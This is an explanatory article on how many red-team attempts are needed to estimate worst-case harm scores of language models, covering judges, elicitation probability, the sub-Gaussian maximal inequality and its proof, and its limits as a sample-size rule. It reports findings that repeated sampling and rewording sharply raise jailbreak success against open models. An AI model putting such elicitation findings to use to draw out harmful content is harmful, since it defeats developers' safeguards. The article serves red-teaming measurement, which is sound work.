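# How many red-team attempts are needed to estimate a worst-case harm score: the square-root-of-log-n law and its limits

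## What does a campaign's worst score estimate?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. Red-teamers who work on language models send prompts meant to draw out behaviour that the developer has tried to prevent, such as help with fraud, and then examine the responses. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that red-teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings (which attacks work, what goes wrong) and that teams increasingly use it to produce numbers. One such number is the worst score that any response received, which tends to rise as a team makes more attempts. Whether the team has made enough attempts depends on what the number is supposed to estimate, and there are at least four candidates.

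### Attempts, judges and scores

An attempt is one prompt to the model and one response from it. A campaign is a set of attempts that a team runs against one model under one plan. A judge, sometimes a person but more often another model, gives each response a harm score.

Some harm scores are graded. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a graded scale to go with a set of 313 forbidden prompts. They objected that most earlier automated judges gave a bare yes or no, often on nothing more than whether the model had refused, so that a rambling and useless answer counted as much as a competent one. Their own judge decides whether the response is a refusal, and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, it computes

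score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

A refusal scores 0. A response rated 4 out of 5 for convincingness (0.75 after rescaling) and 3 out of 5 for specificity (0.5) scores 0.625. Souly and colleagues also trained a small model to imitate this judge with a single five-point rating, so it can give only scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

Other judges give only 0 or 1. Any graded scale becomes a yes-or-no scale once someone picks a cutoff, and people pick different ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) counts a response as harmful if it scores at least 0.75, while *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) counts anything above 0.5. The response that scored 0.625 would count as a success only under the second cutoff. On a yes-or-no scale, the maximum over a campaign is 1 if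 any attempt worked and 0 otherwise, so it provides little information even after a thousand attempts.

### Why the average is not enough

The average harm score describes how a model usually responds to attack, but for the gravest harms an attacker may need only one response. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models receive billions a day. By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. A campaign of 1,000 attempts equals about a thirtieth of a second of that traffic.

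The comparison is a little unfair, because hardly any of those messages resemble a red-teamer's. But if only one in 10,000 did, there would still be 250,000 such messages a day.

The average can also stay the same while the maximum changes. Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful prompts to two Llama 2 chat models and sampled 49 responses per prompt under each of 49 sampling settings. The share of single responses that succeeded stayed near 0.2 under nearly all the settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the models' output more random. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many prompts and raised it for others from almost zero to a small value. These changes roughly cancelled in the average, but more prompts succeeded at least once because even a prompt that succeeds 2% of the time has a 63% chance of doing so in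 49 tries.

### One campaign, four targets

In a hypothetical campaign, a team has a program that writes attack prompts at random. The team draws 1,000 prompts from it, sends each to the model once, and scores the responses on the five-step scale.

| Harm score | Number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 930 |
| 0.25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 17 |
| 0.75 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 |

The scores are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no attempt influences another and every score comes from the same distribution. Real campaigns often meet neither condition. The average score is 0.023, and the maximal harm score, M₁₀₀₀ for a campaign of 1,000 attempts, is 0.75. The team's only observations from the tail, the part of the distribution that describes rare and extreme values, are the 20 responses that scored 0.5 or more.

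An estimate is a number calculated from data, and the estimand is the fixed but unknown quantity it is meant to approximate. The estimate here is 0.75.

One possible estimand is the expected maximum of a campaign of the same size. This is the average worst score the team would get if it repeated the whole campaign again and again with 1,000 fresh attempts each time. The observed 0.75 is a single draw from that collection of worst scores. How the draws spread follows from a short argument. The maximum of n attempts stays at or below a score s only if every attempt does, so for i.i.d. attempts

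P(Mₙ ≤ s) = F(s)ⁿ,

where F(s) is the probability that one attempt scores s or less. Suppose that the true chance of a 0.75 is 0.3%, just as the campaign found, and that a score of 1 never happens. Then 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, of repeat campaigns would fail to reach 0.75, and the expected maximum is 0.74. Now suppose instead that one response in 1,000 also scores 1. About 63% of repeat campaigns would contain such a response, and the expected maximum is 0.90. Yet in that second world a campaign would still come out with no 1s at all 37% of the time, so the team's results are compatible with either figure.

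A team might instead want to estimate a high quantile of the score distribution. The 0.99 quantile, or 99th percentile, is the lowest score that at least 99% of responses do not exceed. In the table, 98% of the responses score 0.25 or less and 99.7% score 0.5 or less, so the estimate is 0.5. A campaign of 1,000 attempts estimates this percentile fairly well. If the true value were higher than 0.5, more than 1% of all responses would score at least 0.75, and the chance of finding three or fewer of them would be at most about 1%. If it were lower than 0.5, at most 1% of all responses would score 0.5 or more, and the chance of finding 20 or more of them would be at most about 0.3%. But 1,000 attempts are too few to estimate the 99.99th percentile, because at most one response in 10,000 exceeds it, and a campaign of this size would contain at most 0.1 such responses on average.

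Developers usually worry about the maximum score over a much larger deployment. Suppose the deployed model faces 10 million prompts of the same kind as the campaign's. If one response in a million scores 1, the top score, at least one such response is almost certain to appear. If the rate is one in a billion, the chance is about 1%. In both cases, the campaign would have shown no 1s with a probability of at least 99.9%, so its results are almost no help in telling the two rates apart. The team needs either vastly more attempts or an assumption about how the tail continues past the highest observed score. Jones and colleagues use such an assumption to make their forecasts for larger deployments.

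Finally, people sometimes mean the worst response the model could ever give. A language model draws each piece of text at random from a list of probabilities, and unless the operator cuts the list short, none of those probabilities is exactly zero. Every response therefore has some chance of appearing, however small. On a scale that stops at 1, the worst possible response scores 1 for practically any model, so no campaign is needed to estimate it. A campaign can supply an example, which Chouldechova and colleagues accept as a legitimate use of red-teaming, a kind of "existence proof" that doesn't attempt measurement. A single attempt that scores 1 is enough for this, but a billion attempts without a 1 would not prove that the model can't produce one, partly because the worst possible response may answer a prompt that the team's program never writes.

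Published comparisons can easily confuse these targets. Chouldechova and colleagues examined one in which an attack method had a success rate of 0.89 and its rival 0.31. The first figure was the share of harmful requests for which at least one of 392 responses was a success, while the second was based on a single response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time on one try has a 0.98 probability of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the gap could have arisen even if the attacks were equally good. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one.

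### Two sources of randomness

Each attempt in the invented campaign used a new prompt, so the scores varied both because some prompts are more dangerous than others and because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Jones and colleagues isolate the variation between responses with the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one sampled response to a fixed prompt shows the harmful behaviour.

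This variation is large. Angell and colleagues sent the 313 StrongREJECT prompts, with no attack applied, to five small open-weight models. They took one response per prompt under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next piece of text, and then sampled 10,000 responses per prompt. The share of prompts with at least one harmful response rose from 1.6% to 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five. Qwen2.5-7B also started at 1.6% but reached 63.9%. Some of the increase may come from judge errors, since a judge that wrongly flags one response in 10,000 would flag something for most prompts. But Nguyen and colleagues found the same pattern with far fewer samples and a different judge. Llama 2 gave no successful response to 50 plain harmful requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one to half of them when each was tried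 100 times.

Prompts matter at least as much. Angell and colleagues also had another model reword each request 25 times, without adversarial intent. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in a thousand with the most harmful rewording.

The number of attempts does not fully describe a campaign. A team could make 1,000 attempts by sampling one response to each of 1,000 prompts, or 100 responses to each of ten prompts. The ten-prompt design measures each prompt's elicitation probability tolerably well but gives very little information about other prompts. The 1,000-prompt design covers the variety of prompts much better, but it cannot distinguish a prompt that always works from one that worked by chance.

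The two designs also lead to different maxima. The maximal harm score is the largest score over both prompts and responses. Jones and colleagues use the worst-query risk, the largest elicitation probability among n prompts, so they take the maximum over prompts only. They forecast it with a quantile, the threshold that a fraction 1/n of all prompts reach. This quantile is a sensible stand-in for the worst-query risk but not equal to it. If elicitation probabilities vary continuously, the largest of n independent draws exceeds the threshold with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which is about 63% for large n.

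### What "reliably" has to specify

A team that wants to know how many attempts will estimate the worst score reliably has to supply three things before anyone can calculate an answer: a target, an error ε that it can live with, and a probability 1 − δ of staying within that error. In symbols, the number of attempts must be large enough that

P(|estimate − target| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

The 1,000 invented attempts are plausibly enough to estimate the 99th percentile with a 95% probability that the error is smaller than one step of the scale. Estimating the expected maximum of a 1,000-attempt campaign to within 0.05, with the same probability, can take many more. If half of all repeat campaigns reached 1 and the other half stopped at 0.75, the team would have to average the maximums of about 24 campaigns, or 24,000 attempts.

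The formula needs adjusting for a deployment because, as Jones and colleagues point out, the maximum over a deployment is a random variable. Two identical deployments can have different worst responses, so even a team that knew the distribution perfectly could only give probabilities for the worst score. Underestimating that score is a more serious error than overestimating it because an underestimate gives the developer false comfort. A team may therefore reasonably require a small chance of underestimation while tolerating a good deal of overestimation.

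If the scores are sub-Gaussian, meaning that their tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution, then the expected maximum of n i.i.d. scores is at most μ + σ√(2 log n), where μ is the mean, σ measures the spread and log is the natural logarithm. This bound grows very slowly with n. Going from a thousand attempts to a million raises √(2 log n) only from 3.7 to 5.3. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the expected maximum, not its value, and the bound does not involve ε or δ. The slow growth therefore does not by itself show that the worst score soon levels off, or how many attempts a campaign needs.

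## Why does the expected maximum grow like the square root of log n?

Suppose harm scores have no upper limit and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that one attempt scores more than t above the mean is at most exp(−t²/2σ²), so the expected number of such scores among n attempts is at most n × exp(−t²/2σ²). This bound equals 1 when t = σ√(2 log n). A campaign of n attempts probably has no scores well above μ + σ√(2 log n), so its largest score should lie near that value or somewhat below it. The square root comes from solving for t, which is squared in the exponent.

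By the same arithmetic, a campaign needs at least 90 attempts before it can expect one score 3σ above the mean, about 3,000 for 4σ, 270,000 for 5σ and 66 million for 6σ. Doubling √(2 log n) requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from ten attempts to 10,000.

The maximal inequality, E[Mₙ] ≤ μ + σ√(2 log n), makes this rough argument rigorous and extends it from normal scores to all sub-Gaussian ones.

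### Sub-Gaussian variables and the variance proxy

A random variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian if there is some σ for which

P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/2σ²) for every t > 0.

This definition looks directly at the tails. Vershynin (2025), in *High-Dimensional Probability*, credits the mathematician Jean-Pierre Kahane with introducing such variables.

Proofs usually start from a different condition, which concerns the moment-generating function. This is the average of exp(λX), treated as a function of the number λ. Rigollet and Hütter (2023), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, define a sub-Gaussian variable with variance proxy σ² as one that satisfies

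E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every real λ.

(They take μ to be zero, which only means subtracting the mean first.) For a normal variable with variance σ², the two sides are equal. The variance proxy is therefore the variance of a normal distribution whose moment-generating function is at least as large as X's.

The exponential gives enormous weight to high scores. If σ is 1 and λ is 3, a score 4 above the mean contributes about 163,000 times as much to the average as a score at the mean. A limit on the average therefore limits how often high scores can occur. Markov's inequality makes this precise: if a variable is never negative and has average A, it reaches a given positive level a with a probability of at most A/a. Applied to exp(λ(X − μ)), with λ > 0, it gives

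P(X − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−λt) × E[exp(λ(X − μ))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2 − λt).

The right-hand side is smallest at λ = t/σ², where it equals exp(−t²/2σ²). The same bound holds for the lower tail, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in the first definition.

Conversely, the tail condition implies a bound on the moment-generating function, but with a larger constant. Rigollet and Hütter derive a bound of exp(4λ²σ²), which corresponds to a variance proxy of 8σ². The two definitions therefore cover the same variables, but the σ in one can be nearly three times the σ in the other, so anyone who takes a value of σ from a published result has to check which definition it uses.

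The variance proxy is never smaller than the variance and can be much larger, so a team can't just put the standard deviation of its observed scores into the inequality. Some variables have no variance proxy. The Laplace distribution, for example, has none because its tails fall only like exp(−t), which makes the average of exp(λX) infinite once λ reaches 1. But any score confined to a fixed range is sub-Gaussian.

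### Proof of the maximal inequality

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be scores with mean μ and variance proxy σ², and let Mₙ be the largest of them. The proof replaces the maximum with a sum, whose expectation is easier to compute. It first takes exponentials of the deviations, because the largest term in a sum of exponentials can outweigh all the others together, which makes the sum a much closer substitute for the maximum. Without the exponentials, the sum of n positive deviations would grow in proportion to n and give far too loose a bound.

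Fix any λ > 0. Jensen's inequality holds that a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. The exponential is convex, so

exp(λE[Mₙ − μ]) ≤ E[exp(λ(Mₙ − μ))].

Because the exponential is also increasing, exp(λ(Mₙ − μ)) is the largest of the n positive numbers exp(λ(Xᵢ − μ)). The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, which gives

E[exp(λ(Mₙ − μ))] ≤ E[exp(λ(X₁ − μ))] + … + E[exp(λ(Xₙ − μ))].

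By the definition of the variance proxy, each of the n terms on the right is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). The whole sum is then at most n × exp(λ²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ leaves

E[Mₙ] − μ ≤ (log n)/λ + λσ²/2.

This holds for every positive λ, so the remaining task is to find the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. For 1,000 attempts and σ = 1, setting λ = 1 gives a bound of 7.41 and λ = 10 gives 5.69. The best choice is λ = √(2 log n)/σ, or 3.72 in this example. The two terms are then equal, each being σ√(log n / 2), and together they come to

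E[Mₙ] ≤ μ + σ√(2 log n).

The bound for 1,000 attempts is 3.72, made up of 1.86 from each term.

Chu and Raginsky (2026), in *Upper and Lower Bounds on Expected Soft Maxima of Gaussian Processes*, study smoothed versions of the maximum. One is essentially the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials exp(λXᵢ), divided by λ. It is never below the true maximum and never more than (log n)/λ above it. The first term, (log n)/λ, is therefore the largest error that replacing the maximum with the sum can introduce, and a large λ makes it small. The second term grows with λ because, for normal scores, the average of exp(λX) comes mostly from scores about λσ² above the mean. At λ = 10 and σ = 1, these are scores near 10, which a campaign of 1,000 attempts will almost never contain. At the best λ, they are scores near σ√(2 log n), which is also the rough argument's estimate of the largest score.

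The proof does not assume that the attempts are independent. It combines different scores only in the sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the variables are dependent. The means need not be equal either, since Chu and Raginsky state the inequality with the largest of the n means in place of μ. The bound therefore holds for a campaign that reuses wording from prompt to prompt, or mixes mild prompts with dangerous ones, as long as σ² is a valid variance proxy for every score.

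### A bound for a single campaign

A team that runs a single campaign may want a limit on that campaign's worst score, not only on the expected maximum. The union bound supplies one. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, and here the events are that attempt 1 scores more than t above the mean, that attempt 2 does so, and so on up to attempt n. Each has a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²), so

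P(Mₙ − μ > t) ≤ n × exp(−t²/2σ²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t shows that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

Mₙ ≤ μ + σ√(2 log(n/δ)).

*Minimum norm interpolation by perceptra* (2023), a paper about neural networks, proves a bound of this form alongside the inequality for the expected maximum. For 1,000 attempts and δ = 0.05, the limit is 4.45σ above the mean, compared with 3.72σ for the bound on the expected maximum. Because the formula divides n by δ, reducing δ has the same effect as increasing n by the same factor. A limit that holds for 99.9% of campaigns of 1,000 attempts is therefore 5.26σ above the mean, the same as the bound on the expected maximum of a million attempts.

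The union bound adds the probabilities as if no two events could happen together. For rare, independent events, this is nearly right. If each of 1,000 independent attempts has a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing some level, the sum is 5% and the exact probability that at least one passes is 4.9%. But if the attempts all pass or all fail together, the true probability is only 0.005%, a thousandth of the sum. The sum is still a valid upper limit in that case, but it is far too high.

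This δ is also a weaker guarantee than a reliable estimate needs, because the limit bounds the worst score only from above. The theorem still allows a campaign's worst score to be far below that limit.

### From slow growth back to a thin tail

Square-root-of-log growth is more than a consequence of thin tails. Under the right conditions it is equivalent to them. A variable X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian exactly when there is a positive number c such that n i.i.d. copies of X satisfy

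E[max |Xᵢ − μ|] ≤ c√(log n) for every n > c.

The statement uses absolute deviations because sub-Gaussian variables have two thin tails, and the ordinary maximum gives information only about the upper one. The condition n > c excludes n = 1, where log n is zero.

One half follows from the maximal inequality. The largest absolute deviation among n scores is the maximum of 2n variables, the n deviations and their negatives. These variables all have the same variance proxy, and the inequality doesn't require independence, so the expected largest absolute deviation is at most σ√(2 log 2n). For n ≥ 2 this is at most 2σ√(log n), so c can be the larger of 2σ and 1.

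The converse starts from the growth condition and has to recover the tail. Markov's inequality comes first. If the expected largest deviation is at most c√(log n), it reaches twice that value at most half the time:

P(max |Xᵢ − μ| ≥ 2c√(log n)) ≤ 1/2.

*The Weighted Generalised Covariance Measure* (2021) uses the same step in the forward direction to show that the largest of n sub-Gaussian variables rarely exceeds a constant multiple of √(log n).

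Independence then turns this fact about n copies into a fact about one. Let p be the probability that a single copy deviates from the mean by at least 2c√(log n). All n independent copies stay below that level with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which must be at least 1/2. Since 1 − p is at most exp(−p), it follows that exp(−np) is at least 1/2, and hence that

P(|X − μ| ≥ 2c√(log n)) ≤ (log 2)/n.

Now write t for 2c√(log n). Then n = exp(t²/4c²), and substituting this for n gives

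P(|X − μ| ≥ t) ≤ (log 2) × exp(−t²/4c²),

which is a Gaussian tail with σ² = 2c². Two details remain, since n has to be a whole number greater than c. For values of t that fall between two whole numbers, rounding n down at most doubles the right-hand side, and 2 log 2 is still below the factor of 2 that the definition allows. For small t, where n would be c or less, a larger constant in front of the exponential is enough, and a somewhat larger σ absorbs that constant.

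The converse can fail without independence. Suppose all n copies are the same variable, as when a team sends the same prompt 1,000 times under greedy decoding and gets the same response each time. The largest deviation then never grows, whatever the tail of X, so the growth condition holds for every variable with a finite mean. Rigollet and Hütter note that the maximum of independent normal variables eventually passes any level, while the maximum of identical ones is always a single draw. A worst score that levels off may therefore reflect either thin tails or attempts that are too alike.

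The converse also needs the growth condition at every large n. At n = 1,000, the condition restricts only the probability of one deviation, which it limits to (log 2)/1,000, or about 0.07%. It does not restrict how quickly the probability of larger deviations falls. For example, a distribution could match a normal one except in its most extreme billionth, where its tail falls like that of a Laplace distribution. Campaigns of up to a million attempts would have almost the same expected maxima under both distributions, but the new distribution is not sub-Gaussian. Its expected maximum eventually grows in proportion to log n, which overtakes c√(log n) for any fixed c.

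### How close is the bound for normal variables?

For n independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1, the exact expected maximum is

E[Mₙ] = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx,

where φ is the normal density, Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x, and the integral runs over all real x. The formula comes from counting the ways in which the maximum can equal x: any one of the n variables takes the value x and the other n − 1 stay below it. The table compares the result with the bound.

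| n | Exact expected maximum | √(2 log n) | Excess of the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 39% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 8% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 6.09 | 6.44 | 6% |

Vershynin calls this slow growth good news for sampling, because it means samples from a normal distribution contain no extreme outliers. Even among a billion values, the largest is typically only about six standard deviations above the mean.

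The bound is too high at every n in the table because exp(−t²/2) overstates the normal tail. At t = 3.72, exp(−t²/2) equals 1 in 1,000, but a standard normal variable exceeds 3.72 only about once in 10,000 draws. It exceeds 3.09 once in 1,000 draws. Rigollet and Hütter give a sharper tail bound, which divides exp(−t²/2) by t√(2π), or about 9 at t = 3.72. The maximal inequality omits this divisor because it uses only properties shared by all sub-Gaussian variables.

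As n grows, the divisor matters less and less. The largest part of the discrepancy, according to DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, is

(log log n + log 4π − 2γ) / (2√(2 log n)),

where γ is Euler's constant, about 0.577. The numerator grows even more slowly than the denominator, so the discrepancy shrinks towards zero. The ratio of E[Mₙ] to √(log n) therefore tends to √2, a limit that *Matching calipers and the precision of index estimation* (2023) gives as the sense in which the bound is sharp. No theorem that covers all sub-Gaussian variables could replace the 2 under the square root with a smaller number.

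The expected maximum approaches √(2 log n) so slowly that this sharpness has little practical value. DasGupta and colleagues recommend that people stop using √(2 log n) as an approximation unless n is "fantastically large". They give an example from signal detection, in which a statistician treats a measurement as a real signal if it exceeds the expected maximum of pure noise. In simulations with 10,000 measurements and 60 weak signals, a cutoff of √(2 log n) detected about six of the signals on average. More accurate cutoffs detected up to about 14, with somewhat more false discoveries.

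Much better approximations are available for independent normal variables. DasGupta and colleagues suggest the level that one variable exceeds with probability 0.56/n (the 0.56 is e raised to the power −γ), which gives 4.87 for a million variables when the exact value is 4.86. Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer a formula that needs only a calculator,

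E[Mₙ] ≈ (0.2069 log log n + 0.942)⁴,

for n between 2 and 100 million. It gives 3.24 for 1,000 variables, the same as the exact value to two decimal places.

Dependence cannot raise the expected maximum of normal variables much above its value for independent ones. DasGupta and colleagues use an inequality that Lai and Robbins published in 1976. It follows from the fact that, for any level a and any form of dependence, the maximum is at most a plus the sum of the amounts by which individual variables exceed a. For 1,000 standard normal variables, the inequality limits the expected maximum to 3.37, only 0.13 above the independent value. Dependence can, however, lower the expected maximum to zero, its value when all 1,000 variables are identical.

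### Other sub-Gaussian distributions

For other distributions, the bound may never become tight. A fair coin toss that pays 1 or −1 has mean 0 and a variance proxy of 1, which Rigollet and Hütter note is the smallest valid one. The expected maximum of ten independent tosses is 0.998, because the maximum is 1 unless all ten lose. The bound is 2.15 for ten tosses and 5.26 for a million.

When scores are unbounded, the expected maximum can grow in proportion to √(log n) but with a smaller constant than the maximal inequality gives. *A Note on High-Probability Analysis of Algorithms* (Attia and Koren, 2024) constructs a symmetric distribution in which values near zero are rare and the probability of an absolute value of at least t is exactly exp(−t²/s²), where s sets the scale. The paper uses it to show that a high-probability bound proportional to √(log(n/δ)) can be the best possible apart from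 its constant. With s = 1, the variance is 1, and comparing power series shows that the smallest variance proxy is also 1, so the maximal inequality gives √(2 log n), as it does for standard normal variables. But the tail falls like exp(−t²) rather than exp(−t²/2), so the expected maximum grows like √(log n). For a million independent copies, it is about 3.7 against a bound of 5.26, and the bound stays about 40% too high however large n becomes.

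Therefore, σ alone does not determine the expected maximum, even roughly. With σ = 1 and a million independent variables, the expected maximum is 1 for the coin toss, 3.7 for Attia and Koren's distribution and 4.86 for the normal. On a harm scale capped at 1, the expected maximum must level off as it does for the coin toss, while √(2 log n) keeps rising.

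## Can the inequality be turned into a sample size?

A team that is planning a campaign needs the maximal inequality in reverse. It has a harm score in mind and wants to know how many attempts it will take to get there. Suppose it wants the expected maximum to reach μ + t. The inequality limits the expected maximum to μ + σ√(2 log n), so σ√(2 log n) must be at least t. Solving for n gives

n ≥ exp(t²/2σ²).

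This looks like a sample-size formula, but it gives only a lower limit on the number of attempts.

### Necessary but never sufficient

With fewer than exp(t²/2σ²) attempts, the expected maximum is below μ + t. This holds for every distribution with variance proxy σ², whether or not the attempts are independent, so at least exp(t²/2σ²) attempts are necessary for the expected maximum to reach μ + t.

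Running exp(t²/2σ²) attempts is never enough to bring the expected maximum up to the target t, because the proof of the inequality replaces the largest of n positive numbers with their sum, which is strictly larger when n is at least two. For some distributions, no number of attempts is enough. If a coin toss pays 1 or −1, the formula gives 2,981 tosses for a target of 4, which no toss can reach.

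Normal scores can reach the target, but 2,981 attempts are far too few. The table shows the expected maximum in standard deviations above the mean, calculated with the approximation from Balakrishnan and colleagues, and the chance of seeing a score above 4σ, calculated from the exact normal tail.

| Independent attempts | Expected maximum | Chance of at least one score above 4σ |
|---|---|---|
| 2,981 | 3.55 | 9% |
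| 10,000 | 3.85 | 27% |
| 18,000 | 4.00 | 43% |
| 95,000 | 4.38 | 95% |

SAS's *Extreme values* (2019), a statistics tutorial, uses the same 4σ level to show that whether a value counts as extreme depends on sample size. A single draw exceeds 4σ about three times in 100,000, but more than a quarter of samples of 10,000 draws contain such a value.

A team that wants a 95% chance of seeing a 4σ score needs 32 times as many attempts as the formula gives. About a factor of ten comes from the loose tail bound, which puts the chance of a 4σ score at 1 in 2,981 instead of 1 in 32,000. The other factor of three comes from the 95% requirement, since seeing an event of small probability p with that confidence takes about 3/p independent attempts. The formula omits this second factor because it has no term for the required confidence.

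### What an error in σ does to the answer

The formula squares σ and puts it inside an exponential, so small errors in σ become large errors in n. Suppose the team assumes that σ is 1 and wants a score 4 above the mean. The formula then gives 2,981 attempts, but it gives 259 if σ is really 1.2 and about 268,000 if σ is really 0.8. If σ is uncertain by 20% in either direction, the largest estimate of n is therefore about 1,000 times the smallest.

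The number of attempts is even more sensitive to σ when the target is further from the mean. For a score 5 above the mean, the same three values of σ give about 5,900, 268,000 and 304 million attempts.

If the team knew that its scores were normal, it could estimate σ to within 20% with 95% probability from about 50 scores, and to within about 4% from 1,000. Even with 1,000 scores, the sample size calculated for the 4σ target could be anywhere from roughly 1,500 to 6,300.

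For other distributions, a precise estimate of the standard deviation may not help, because σ² in the formula is the variance proxy. For a yes-or-no score with success probability μ, the smallest valid variance proxy is

σ² = (1 − 2μ) / (2 log((1 − μ)/μ)),

a result that *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) rederives and credits to Kearns and Saul. It equals the variance only when μ is 1/2, as *On strict sub-Gaussianity, optimal proxy variance and symmetry for bounded random variables* (2019) shows. At μ = 1/10,000, the standard deviation is 0.01 but σ is 0.23.

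Putting the standard deviation into the maximal inequality makes it false. With 10,000 attempts, the supposed upper limit on the expected maximum would be 0.04, while the true expected maximum is 0.63. Using the correct σ makes the inequality true again, but choosing a sample size from it is circular. The formula then gives 1/μ, or about 10,000, as the number of attempts needed for the expected maximum to reach 1. To calculate that number, the team must already know the success probability μ, which the campaign was supposed to estimate.

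### Scores with an upper limit

Most harm scores have a fixed range, which gives a variance proxy without any data. Any variable confined to the interval from a to b is sub-Gaussian with variance proxy (b − a)²/4, by Hoeffding's lemma (1963). On a scale from 0 to 1, σ is therefore at most 1/2.

Rigollet and Hütter prove the lemma by differentiating the logarithm of the moment-generating function twice. The second derivative is the variance of a reweighted distribution that gives higher scores more weight (or lower scores, if λ is negative). The reweighted scores still lie in the interval, so their variance is at most (b − a)²/4, the variance of a score that is at each end half the time. Integrating this bound twice gives λ²(b − a)²/8, the exponent that the definition of the variance proxy requires.

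With σ = 1/2, the maximal inequality becomes

E[Mₙ] ≤ μ + √(log n / 2).

The square root is 0.99 at n = 7 and 1.02 at n = 8. From eight attempts onwards, the bound on the expected maximum is above the top of the scale, so any score satisfies it. Inverting the inequality gives n ≥ exp(2t²), and since t cannot be more than 1, the formula never requires more than eight attempts.

In the invented campaign of 1,000 attempts, the average score was 0.023. The formula gives seven as the number of attempts needed for the expected maximum to reach the top score of 1. But if one response in 1,000 scores 1, seven attempts have a 0.7% chance of producing that score.

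The lemma can't be improved without more information about the scores, because a yes-or-no score with μ = 1/2 has σ = 1/2. A team that knows more about its scores could use a smaller σ, but the bound may still be loose. For the yes-or-no score with μ = 1/10,000 and σ = 0.23, the bound for 1,000 attempts is 0.87, while the expected maximum is 0.095.

### A catastrophic response in one attempt out of 10,000

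On a scale with no upper limit, the team has to assume a value of σ or estimate one from its scores. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, except that one attempt in 10,000 triggers a catastrophic response, which scores 10 above the mean. A campaign of 1,000 independent attempts misses every such response with probability 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. When it does, its data are 1,000 draws from a normal distribution, just as they would be for a model without the catastrophic response, so no test of normality can detect the problem.

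The rare response barely changes the standard deviation, which rises from 1 to 1.005, but it has a much larger effect on the variance proxy. The sub-Gaussian tail bound must allow a score 10 above the mean to occur once in 10,000 attempts, so exp(−100/(2σ²)) has to be at least 1/10,000, and σ has to be at least 2.33. A team that used σ = 1 would calculate that the expected maximum can't reach 10 with fewer than exp(50) attempts, or about 5 × 10²¹, even though one attempt in 10,000 scores that high on average.

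Collecting more scores does not remove the difficulty. Consider any procedure that computes an upper limit for σ from n scores. When the scores are normally distributed, it usually returns some moderate value. Now add a response so rare that n attempts have a 99% chance of missing it, with a score so high that the true σ is far above that value. In 99% of campaigns, the data are the same as before, so the procedure usually returns the same limit, which is now too low. If the rare response instead has a random score with a Laplace tail, no valid σ exists.

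*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) uses a pair of distributions of this kind. Both consist mostly of the same normal distribution, and they differ only in a rare component that a sample of size n may miss. With 200 observations and a 5% error probability, the rare component makes up about 1.5% of the population, or three observations on average. These observations belong to the population even when they look like outliers, so removing them changes the quantity being estimated. In red-teaming, they can be the catastrophic responses that the team is looking for.

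Their results also show that a sample can supply a lower limit for the variance that is valid for every distribution with finite variance. An upper limit requires an assumption about how much of the variance comes from observations of moderate size, and the data can't verify that assumption. The sample-size formula needs an upper limit because if the true σ is larger than the assumed one, exp(t²/2σ²) is too high, and the team may conclude that a score is out of reach when it isn't.

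Bahadur and Savage published the underlying impossibility result, which concerns the mean, in 1956. For any method that computes a finite interval for the mean from a sample, there are distributions with finite variance for which the interval almost never contains the true mean. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) notes that this holds for samples of any size, even if all moments exist. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) explains that this happens because a small probability placed far away moves the mean a long way but has almost no effect on any statistic computed from a finite sample.

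Using a known range for the scores is one way to avoid the problem for the mean. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a response that occurs once in 10,000 attempts can change the mean by at most 0.0001. The same response can raise the maximum from 0 to 1, so a known range does not help there.

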